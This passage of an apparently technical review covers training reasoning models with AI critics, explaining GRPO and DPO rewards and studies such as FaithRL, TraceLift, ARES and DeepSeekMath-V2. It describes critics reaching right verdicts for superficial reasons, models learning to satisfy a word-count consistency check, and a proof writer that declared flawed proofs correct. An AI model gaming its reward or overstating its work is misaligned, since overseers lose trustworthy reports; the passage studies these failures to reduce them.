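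Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, turned a check of this kind into a reward for individual steps. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several documents. Some of the questions had no answer in the documents, and the right response was then to decline. Each question came with annotated evidence, meaning the smallest set of facts needed to answer it. A verifier passed a step only if the step stuck to those facts. This is stricter than groundedness, since a true but irrelevant statement from the documents fails too. (The researchers call the property faithfulness, but they do not test whether the answer depends on the steps.)

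The verifier's marks determined which steps the update affected. Training reinforced only the supported steps when a response did better than the average for its question, and discouraged only the unsupported steps when it did worse. It therefore didn't discourage sound reasoning when a later mistake made the answer wrong, or reinforce an invented fact when the answer happened to be right.

During training, the share of supported steps in the 7-billion-parameter model's chains rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for right answers did not meaningfully increase this share. The rise is unsurprising because the training rewarded supported steps, so the effect on answers is more informative. Averaged over three test sets, the model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, 7.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% after ordinary GRPO. The share of correct responses was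 nearly the same (82.4% and 82.8%).

The grounding check accounts for only part of this improvement. Gui and colleagues also changed the outcome reward so that a wrong answer scored lower than declining to answer. That change alone reduced wrong answers to 8.8%, while the grounding check alone reduced them to 12.0%. Each change alone also lowered the share of correct responses, to 79.8% with the new reward and 77.8% with the grounding check, but combining them avoided most of that loss. The method added about 14% to the computing time. A bigger obstacle is that it needs annotated evidence, which most real documents lack.

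Pham and colleagues trained a checker without annotated evidence, using steps that other language models had labelled and relying mainly on labels the models agreed on. They then used GRPO to train three small models, either with a reward for the answer alone or with the checker's score added. For the smallest model, at 1.7 billion parameters, training on answers alone lowered the share of grounded steps from 67.7% to 63.6%, while adding the checker's score raised it to 74.6%. For the largest, at 8 billion, the share was 78.3% before training, 76.1% with the answer reward alone and 79.1% with the checker's score added. Answers also improved slightly. One of the two models that measured these shares had helped label the checker's training data, and the other came from the same family as another labeller, so the gains may partly reflect biases the checker shares with the models that evaluated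 it.

A much smaller model can also run the check. FaithRL, the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), uses a dedicated checker, HHEM-2.1, to compare each sentence of the chain with the source. When a sentence fails, the system cuts the chain there and has the policy write a new continuation from the sentences that passed.

In some domains, developers do not need a model judge. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that first teaches the policy to write reasoning chains in a fixed structure. Parsing rules then extract the claims, and a calculation, a rule or a solver scores each one between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted average of those scores. Fluent wording does not affect the scores, but the method requires a rigid format and a known truth to compare each claim with, and a lease or a medical history has neither.

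### How often critics catch a bad step

Pham and colleagues also measured how well critics recognise ungrounded steps. Their test set has 2,044 steps from 437 chains, which people labelled by hand with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82). They scored critics from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of bad steps that a critic flags with the share of flagged steps that are actually bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5, GPT-5.4 scored 78.5, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5, and Qwen3-8B scored only 49.6. The researchers chose chains on which judge models had disagreed, so critics should do better on ordinary material. Small models did badly on this test, although they are popular as critics because they are cheap to run.

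*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests critics on mathematical reasoning with errors in known places. It uses 450 solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. In one task, the critic read the solution up to and including the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In another, it read the whole solution and had to find the bad step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

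| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: bad steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole chain: bad chains flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole chain: bad step located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole chain: sound chains flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

False alarms matter as much as detections. If 20 out of 100 chains contained a bad step, a critic with o4-mini's rates would flag about 19 of those 20 and about 32 of the 80 sound chains, so most of its alarms would be wrong. The critics did much better when they judged one step at a time, which is a good argument for using step-level critics instead of a single reading of the whole chain.

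Critics were worse at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps in reasoning chains and asked critics to rate each chain's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the critics' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. Reference ratings from GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. Across individual chains, the critics' ratings correlated weakly with the reference ratings, at 0.33 at best. The researchers suggest that the critics rated chains as complete because the text read smoothly. Because the reference ratings came from a model rather than people, the exact size of the overrating is uncertain.

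All three critics are from 2025 and have newer successors, and the study used only one prompt per task, so its figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current critics. The study also uses "faithfulness" to mean that the steps follow and none are missing. A careful enough reader could check both from the text.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Developers usually evaluate a critic by how often its verdict matches a person's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also examined whether the reasons match. The researchers used a dataset in which experts had compared two responses and explained their choice. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate, specific points, and the researchers kept the cases with three to seven points. The critic had to list its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another model then paired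 the critic's reasons with the expert's points, using each reason at most once. The resulting score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's points that the critic's reasons matched.

In one case, the prompt asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred response B, mainly because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 noted that A's options were too long and lacked the name, and it identified three of the expert's four points. o3-mini identified none of them. It praised B for its emoji and for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the advertisements were that short.

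The pattern was similar across 19 models. o3 and o3-mini had about the same verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Scores from two matching models agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983), so the choice of matching model made little difference.

A critic may score low even when its reasons are true, because it may notice a real fault that the expert left out. The researchers call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that feigns its developers' goals during training. The study contains no evidence of this, and reliance on superficial cues is enough to explain the results.

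Training a critic only on its verdicts encourages it to use such cues. After the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and vague remarks about style became more common.

Their remedy was to multiply two rewards:

R = R(rationale) × R(outcome).

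The outcome part is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. The rationale part is average precision, an information-retrieval measure that gives more credit for good reasons near the top of the list. Suppose the expert made four points and the critic's first, second and fifth reasons match three of them. At those positions, the share of reasons so far that match is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the reward is the sum of these shares divided by the expert's four points, or 0.65. If the same three matches came third, fourth and fifth, the reward would be 0.36. A wrong verdict earns nothing in either case.

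With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost vanished. The critic's verdicts also became more accurate, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% for the critic trained on verdicts alone. On creative writing tasks, which were outside the training data, rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Even so, a policy trained with the new critic scored 69.1% on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only critic.

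The remedy requires experts to write down their reasons, which is expensive. It also doesn't show whether the critic's listed reasons produced its verdict. A critique is itself a chain of thought, and it can be unfaithful in the same way as the policy's. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers rewarded only the reasons, and the critic began to give verdicts that disagreed with them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts makes good reasons and right verdicts appear together, but nobody altered a reason to see whether the verdict would change. Meta-verification, which checks whether the faults listed in a critique exist, doesn't show whether those faults led to the verdict either.

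### Which errors a better critic can mend

Many of these errors have known remedies. Fine-tuning on labelled examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on Pham and colleagues' test from 49.6 to 71.2. Listing the types of error in the prompt, instead of only asking whether each step was grounded, raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 68.8 to 77.5. Mittal and Arike found that their three critics tended to miss different bad steps, and estimate that together the critics could catch more than 98%. But if one critic's objection were enough to reject a step, their false alarms would also add up.

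A critic's preferences for position, style or length can also be corrected. Averaging its judgments over both orders of the responses reduces position bias, and training on reasons made Wang, Liu and colleagues' critic less likely to reward style. Length bias is harder to correct because longer responses are sometimes better. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on either human or AI feedback wrote longer responses than the fine-tuned model, and that people still preferred those responses after a correction for length. Other mistakes occur because the critic lacks information. For example, it cannot tell whether a lease contains a 90-day rule without seeing the lease, which developers can supply.

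The text of a chain does not show what produced the answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *FaithCoT-Bench* when they tried to test critics on faithfulness in the sense used here, which is whether a chain reflects the model's internal reasoning. They collected more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. They could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so two annotators looked for signs in the text that usually accompany unfaithfulness. The most common signs were skipped steps and explanations that mentioned only the evidence on one side. The annotators marked more than 300 chains as unfaithful.

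The researchers then compared eleven ways of detecting those chains. The best was usually a language model that read the whole chain and judged its faithfulness. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject, it beat a judge that looked for errors in each step, which fits the point that a chain can faithfully report a mistaken argument. Its F1 score varied a good deal with the model that wrote the chain. Averaged over the four subjects, it was 74 for Llama 3.1 8B, 71 for Qwen2.5-7B, 57 for GPT-4o-mini and 47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

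Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful chains. That may be true, but F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful chains are rarer, and the stronger models had fewer chains labelled unfaithful. Random guessing scored about 40 on the Llama chains and 23 on the Gemini ones, so part of the decline in F1 is unrelated to how convincing the chains were.

The study also tested methods that do more than read the chain. Some alter the chain and check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did, and others use the model's token probabilities. Both groups generally scored lower than the judges, although on the biology questions removing steps detected Gemini's unfaithful chains better than the judge did (66.7 against 42.5). The ranking favours the judges because the labels came from people reading the text, and a critic that reads for the same signs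 will agree with those labels whether or not they capture faithfulness. A method that finds that the answer does not depend on a plausible chain is marked wrong if the annotators saw no problem with the chain.

Shen and colleagues present their labels as a practical substitute and propose to compare them with evidence from inside the model. Until someone does, a high score on this benchmark shows only that a critic can detect visible signs of unfaithfulness, which is useful for sorting chains. Chain D in the lease example has no such signs, so the annotators would have marked it as faithful, as would a critic that always matched their labels.

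## How a critic's score changes the model

GRPO uses a critic's score for each chain of reasoning, while DPO uses pairs in which the critic rated one chain above the other. The update rule and the way developers combine the critic's score with other rewards can determine whether training makes chains with invented facts more or less common.

### GRPO: scoring each chain against its group

A reward of 0.7 is good on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so a training algorithm needs an estimate of the reward to expect on each question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model to make this estimate. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead has the model being trained answer the same question several times, and uses the average reward of those answers as the estimate. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from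 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

For a question q, the policy writes G outputs o₁ to o_G, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage means that the output did better than its group. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

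The update then changes the policy's parameters to increase an objective. As *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes it, the objective is the average, over many questions and groups, of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ), with

ρᵢₜ = π(oᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens) / π_old(oᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens).

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in output i, and oᵢₜ is its token at position t. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under π_old, the version of the policy that generated the output. The ratio starts at 1, and increasing the objective raises it for tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in outputs with a negative advantage.

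The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token in an above-average output had a probability of 10%, raising it past 12% adds nothing more to the objective. This limits how far one batch of scores can move the policy. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only to movement in the intended direction, and the update can still fully correct a token that has moved the wrong way. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from a reference model, but *AgentMath* leaves it out to encourage exploration.

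Every token in an output shares the same advantage. If chain B in the lease example scores above average, the update reinforces its invented 90-day rule along with its correct counting of days. Gui and colleagues designed their step-level method, described in the previous section, to avoid this.

### Adding or multiplying the critic's score

Suppose that chains A to D form one group, with outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. This is a simplification, because a real group shares a single prompt and chain D's prompt contained an extra hint. Suppose also that a critic with access to the lease gives chain A 0.9, chain B 0.3 because it invents a rule, chain C 0.6 because its steps are sound but contradict its answer, and chain D 0.9 because its text is the same as chain A's.

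Developers could add half the critic's score to the outcome reward, which gives total rewards of 1.45, 1.15, 0.30 and 1.45. Or they could multiply the outcome reward by the critic's full score, which gives 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0.9. The resulting advantages are as follows.

| Chain | Outcome | Critic | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, sum | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
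| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.67 | −1.35 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

When the scores are added, the critic's low score cuts chain B's advantage from 0.58 to 0.13, but the update still makes the invented rule more likely, because chain C's wrong answer lowers the group's average enough to keep chain B above it. To push chain B below average in this group, the weight on the critic's score would have to rise from one half to more than two thirds. When the scores are multiplied, chain B falls well below average, because a right answer gets little reward if its chain is poor.

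The product gives every wrong answer zero, however good its chain, so on a hard question where every answer in a group is wrong, it can't rank them. The sum would still rank their chains by the critic's score. This might help the policy improve, but the critic's score alone would determine which wrong answers are reinforced.

Chains A and D have equal advantages in every column, and no weight or formula for combining the two rewards can separate them.

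Nor does a small weight guarantee a small influence, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether the next action of a computer-using agent, such as a click, is right. The model writes a reason and then a verdict. During ordinary GRPO training, some of its reasons supported an action that its verdict rejected, which is the same fault as in chain C. The researchers therefore used the reward

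R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × consistency.

The consistency check counts approving words such as "valid" and disapproving ones such as "incorrect" in the reason, and compares the result with the verdict. If the counts are equal, Qwen3-8B judges which verdict the reason supports. With this reward, consistency rose from 90.5% to 99.6%. Accuracy on 738 human-labelled actions was 65.3%, compared with 66.1% after ordinary GRPO, a difference of six actions.

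The formula for advantages may explain how a weight of 0.05 could have so much effect. If all 16 outputs in a group have right verdicts and correct formatting, but one gives a reason that contradicts its verdict, that output scores 0.95 and the others score 1. After normalisation, its advantage is −3.9, the same as if the only difference in the group had been one wrong verdict.

Wu and colleagues measured consistency with the same formula they used as the reward, so the training critic also scored the improvement. The model certainly learned to satisfy the word count. Its reasons probably also agree with its verdicts more often, but confirming how much more often would require a different judge.

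*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplicative reward to train small models that check users' requests against a list of policies. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the rating becomes a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 on the reward for the verdict. This is meant to give a larger reward to a verdict that is "correct because the reasoning was sound". Wrong verdicts have negative rewards, so *ADAGUARD* restricts their multiplier so that poor reasoning increases the penalty but good writing cannot reduce it.

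Kazemi Rad and colleagues also normalise separate rewards, such as those for formatting and for correct verdicts, before adding them, so that the one with the widest spread does not dominate. In the lease example, if developers normalised the outcome rewards and the critic's scores separately, then added half of each normalised score to the matching normalised reward, chain B would get −0.18 instead of 0.13.

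In the study's tests, adding the judge's rating to the rest of the reward raised the model's F1 score on unseen policies from 78.1 to 80.0. The test labels came from the same synthetic pipeline as the training data, with some human checking, and not from the training judge. But the rating also led the model to write out its reasoning for 37% of policies instead of 25%, and a version trained with neither the judge nor the study's reward for selective reasoning also scored about 80 by reasoning on nearly every policy. The judge may therefore have helped mainly by making the model reason more often, rather than by improving its reasoning.

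### When every chain gets the same score

If a critic gives every chain in a group the same score, the score doesn't help rank them. When developers add the score to the outcome reward, every reward rises by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the increase. When they multiply the reward by the score, the differences between rewards and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. In the lease example, the advantages would return to their values without a critic, which are 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58.

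If all the answers in the group are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards only right answers, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

A nearly constant score can do more harm than a constant one. Suppose four chains all reach the right answer and the critic scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the update penalizes the fourth chain as much as it would penalize a wrong answer among three right ones, even if the 0.01 difference is only noise in the critic's scores.

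Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a judge of this kind in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a detailed marking scheme for reasoning about programming problems and recorded 600 of its scores during training. It gave full marks to 573 of the chains of reasoning, and its scores averaged 0.990.

### TraceLift: can another model use the reasoning?

The main method in that study, TraceLift, divides the work between two models. The planner, which is the policy, writes reasoning about a programming or mathematics problem. The executor, a model from the same family whose parameters stay fixed, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the program or answer. Program tests or a comparison with the known answer then decide whether the result is right. The planner's reward is

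R = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × q × u.

V is 1 if the executor's result is right and 0 otherwise. The quality score q, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model given only the problem and the reasoning. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each measured over three attempts.

Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three attempts on its own and in all three with a certain chain. The uplift is 0.67, and with a quality score of 0.9 the total reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.8. If the chain instead reduces the executor's successes from two in three to one in three, the uplift is −0.33 and the second term subtracts 0.15. Because the quality score multiplies the uplift, the reward penalizes a harmful chain more if it reads well.

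Han and colleagues trained a reward model for q instead of using the generous prompted judge. The training data covered 6,000 problems, each with one good chain and several copies into which a language model had inserted a fault, such as an arithmetic slip or a missing case. On unseen mathematics problems, the reward model scored the good chain above a faulty copy 99% of the time. Its scores averaged 0.93 for good chains and 0.27 for faulty ones, a gap more than wide enough to rank the chains in a group. It may do less well on the errors that a planner makes naturally, since the test faults were produced in the same way as the training faults.

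The researchers compared TraceLift with training on V alone. The figures below are the percentages of test items solved across four programming and four mathematics benchmarks.

| Planner | Subject | Untrained | V alone | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
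| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

TraceLift did better in all six cases, although usually by only one to three points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, in mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. In these runs, the researchers updated only a small set of parameters added to the planner. When they updated all of the planner's parameters instead, the gain fell to 1.8 points.

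A programming problem that asks for the number of vowels in a word, counting "y" only at the end, shows what the extra reward can teach. The planner trained on V alone sometimes listed "y" among the vowels and then added a separate rule for a final "y", so the executor could count it twice. The TraceLift planner mentioned "y" only in the separate rule. Its chains were also shorter, averaging 136 tokens compared with 166 for the planner trained on V alone, so the improvement did not come from writing more.

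In programming experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed parts of the reward. When they kept the quality score but dropped the uplift, the planner solved 51.6% of the items, slightly fewer than with V alone. They suggest that a chain can be coherent and still too vague to help the executor. Using only q × u gave 52.7%, because the executor can succeed more often with a chain than without one and still usually write a wrong program.

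Replacing the trained reward model with the prompted judge gave 51.5%. When the judge gives every chain full marks, q is always 1 and the reward becomes 0.5 × V + 0.5 × u. The executor's success rate without reasoning is the same for every chain in a group, apart from sampling error, so subtracting the group's mean removes it from u. That leaves only the executor's success with each chain, which V already measures. TraceLift then becomes an outcome reward with more attempts, which explains why its advantage over V alone disappeared. It does not explain why the result was 0.7 points lower than with V alone, but that difference is about nine of some 1,200 test items and could be chance.

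Han and colleagues measured the improvement with program tests and answer matching, which work very differently from the reward model that graded the reasoning. But they used the same kind of executor as in training, so the planner might have learned to suit that model. To check this in mathematics, they had the planners write the final answers themselves. The Qwen2.5-7B planner trained with TraceLift scored 70.2%, compared with 65.6% for the one trained on V alone, so its advantage did not depend on the executor.

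Uplift shows that a chain affects a second model's answer, but not that it produced the first model's answer. Chains A and D have the same text, so an executor should benefit equally from both. Chain B could also produce uplift, because an executor that applies the 90-day rule will correctly answer no. TraceLift would then depend on its quality score to penalize chain B.

### ARES: scores followed by corrections

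*ARES* (Byun, Chun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, used the critic in both stages of training. It trained small models, with 251 million and 790 million parameters, to write reasoning about questions with images. The critic, Claude 3 Haiku, scored each sentence from 0 to 1 by how much it helped solve the problem. *ARES* subtracted 0.5 from each score and used the result as a reward in PPO, with each sentence counting as one action. Without the subtraction, every sentence with a score above zero would have added to the total reward, so a model could have increased its reward by padding its reasoning.

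After this stage, some chains contained repeated or unfinished sentences. A low score makes an unfinished sentence less likely, including any useful part of it, but doesn't show the model how to finish it. Haiku therefore corrected the chains, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the corrected versions. They ran this cycle of scoring and correction twice on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and once on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images that require general knowledge.

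On ScienceQA, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 85.95% to 88.38% over the two cycles. The two rounds of reinforcement learning added 0.75 and 0.07 points, and the two rounds of corrections added 1.11 and 0.50. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from imitating Haiku's corrections and a third from its scores. The larger model improved from 90.26% to 91.09%. On A-OKVQA, the two models gained 4.5 and 2.4 points. The researchers also changed the part of the system that picks the answer, so the comparison with the original models does not isolate the effect of better reasoning.

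After reinforcement learning, the policy began to explain why the other options were wrong, a behavior Byun and colleagues describe as emergent. But their instructions to Haiku mentioned the process of elimination as something to consider when scoring, so the policy may have learned what the critic had been told to look for.

The datasets' answer keys measured accuracy independently of the critic. To judge the quality of the reasoning, GPT-4o compared each new chain with one from the original model, in random order, and preferred the new one about 70% of the time. GPT-4o comes from a different company than Haiku, which makes it a better judge than Haiku would have been. But it is also a language model reading the same kind of text, so it may share some of Haiku's preferences, such as for fuller explanations. No people compared the chains.

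*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, concludes that step-level scores are often better than whole-answer scores for choosing among finished chains of reasoning. It finds their advantage less clear during reinforcement learning, where rewarding the outcome sometimes works better because step-level scores are noisier.

### Grading the reasons of an AI-text detector

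REVEAL, a system for detecting text written by AI, adds a critic's score directly to the outcome reward. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement*, first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 24,000 explanations that OpenAI's o3 had written with the right label in view. They then chose 10,000 texts on which the model's verdict varied from one attempt to the next. For each text, the model wrote eight chains, and a variant of GRPO updated it with the reward

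R = accuracy + format + consistency.

The accuracy term is the usual outcome reward, and a badly formatted output loses a point. For the consistency term, GPT-4o reads the text, the reasoning and the verdict. It separately scores whether the reasoning supports the verdict, whether it is coherent and grounded in the text, and how specific it is.

GPT-4o was itself poor at telling human from AI text, with an accuracy of 52.3% on the study's benchmark, compared with 96.3% for REVEAL. It could check whether a chain supported its verdict and whether a quoted phrase appeared in the text, but it could do little to judge whether the phrase was good evidence. In one example, REVEAL treats the clumsy wording "released publicly and released" as an error typical of AI rephrasing. A critic can confirm that the phrase appears in the text, but a careless person could also have written it.

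Reinforcement learning made the verdicts only slightly more accurate, raising accuracy from 96.16% to 96.30% on the study's own benchmark and from 88.69% to 89.87% on average over four others. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested removing the whole second stage but not GPT-4o's score alone, so it is unknown how much the critic contributed to these gains.

Accuracy was measured against known labels, independently of GPT-4o. The evidence for better reasoning is much weaker. It consists of a few examples and a graph of the consistency reward rising during training, so the critic used in training also judged the reasoning.

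Son and colleagues test more directly what a critic's score adds in mathematics. They trained their small model in three ways: with ordinary GRPO, with a language model's score added to the reward, and with a reward based on agreement between the solutions in a group. Across five benchmarks, training with the agreement reward beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 points and training with the language model's score by 3.7. The language model's score therefore added about 2.3 points, but the policy's own solutions gave a more useful ranking without calls to an outside judge. The size of the 6.0-point gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6). All the results were graded against known answers, so neither reward was used to measure its own effect.

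### DPO: learning from pairs

With DPO, the critic or another source of feedback selects a preferred chain y_w and a rejected chain y_l for each question x before the update begins. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and showed that a simple loss on such pairs can replace both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The derivation starts from a goal common in training on preferences, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from a reference policy π_ref. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that best meets this goal as

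π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This policy makes each chain more or less likely than the reference does, depending on its reward. β sets how strongly the goal penalises departures from the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, and the last term is the same for both chains, so it cancels out. The probability that y_w beats y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues' reward model, described in the previous section, uses the same rule in a different notation. Substituting the policy in training, π, for π* gives the DPO loss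 for one pair:

L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

At the start, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the policy makes the preferred chain ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall while both chains become less likely, as long as the rejected chain's probability falls by a larger factor.

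A preference pair records which chain is better but not by how much. The loss is the same whether the critic scored the chains 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.89. This protects the policy from badly scaled scores, but it gives an accidental preference the same weight as a clear one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared two sources of pairs. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4o's reasoning about images. For the first source, the model wrote 32 chains for each question. The researchers kept the questions it answered correctly 25% to 85% of the time and paired chains that ended in right answers with chains that ended in wrong ones, which gave 64,800 pairs. The second source was RLAIF-V, an existing set of 80,000 pairs built from AI feedback.

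On eight benchmarks, the model's average score when reasoning step by step was 74.4 before DPO, 74.6 after training on the AI-feedback pairs and 75.3 after training on the correctness pairs. On charts, the three scores were 83.0, 83.0 and 84.2, and on mathematics with images they were 50.6, 50.8 and 52.1.

This is weak evidence against AI feedback in general, because the two sets of pairs differ in more than their source. RLAIF-V is meant to reduce false claims about images and consists mainly of ordinary photographs. The correctness pairs came from questions about charts, mathematics and general knowledge, which are much closer to the benchmarks. On three broader benchmarks, the two versions differed by only 0.3 points (53.2 and 53.5, compared with 52.0 before DPO).

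The benchmarks measured the improvement using answer keys, without an AI critic. Like the feedback behind the correctness pairs, this evaluation depended only on final answers. If the lease question were in the training set, the correctness method could pair chain B with chain C and train the model to prefer the invented rule. A critic given the lease could instead pair chain A with chain B and train the model to avoid that rule.

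## A detailed case: proof writers trained against a proof checker

The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025, gives the fullest public account of a model learning to reason from another model's critiques. Shao and colleagues trained a critic to find faults in mathematical proofs, then trained a proof writer to produce proofs in which the critic finds none. They call the critic a verifier and the proof writer a generator.

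### Teaching the verifier to grade

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of the Art of Problem Solving website, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek reasoning model wrote candidate proofs. Its first attempts were short and error-prone, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't score 1.

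The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives its own score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

which becomes zero if the output doesn't follow the required format. The update method was GRPO.

This reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that identifies the missing case and gives 0.5 earns the full reward, but so does one that gives 0.5 after reporting an algebra mistake that the proof doesn't contain. Critics that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons came up earlier, but the problem is more serious here because the proof writer will later use these critiques to revise its work.

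### Meta-verification

To catch invented faults, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's critiques and trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and checks whether each fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it lists are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they all hold up, unless it misdescribes the proof or gives a score that doesn't fit its own findings. The verifier's reward then became

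R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The complaint about the non-existent algebra mistake now earns nothing, although its score of 0.5 is right.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, whose output was also part of the training reward, so only new expert grades could confirm the size of the improvement.

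Meta-verification also doesn't catch faults that a critique misses. The meta-verifier's instructions are to accept a critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. In the example, a verifier that overlooks the missing case and gives the proof a 1 earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, more than it would get for the right score with an invented reason. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises oversights. Shao and colleagues divided the work this way because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

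### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

The verifier's score could serve as the proof writer's whole reward. However, the researchers noticed that when they asked the writer to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The writer produces a proof, then a critique of that proof in the verifier's format, ending in a score s′. With s now standing for the verifier's score, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

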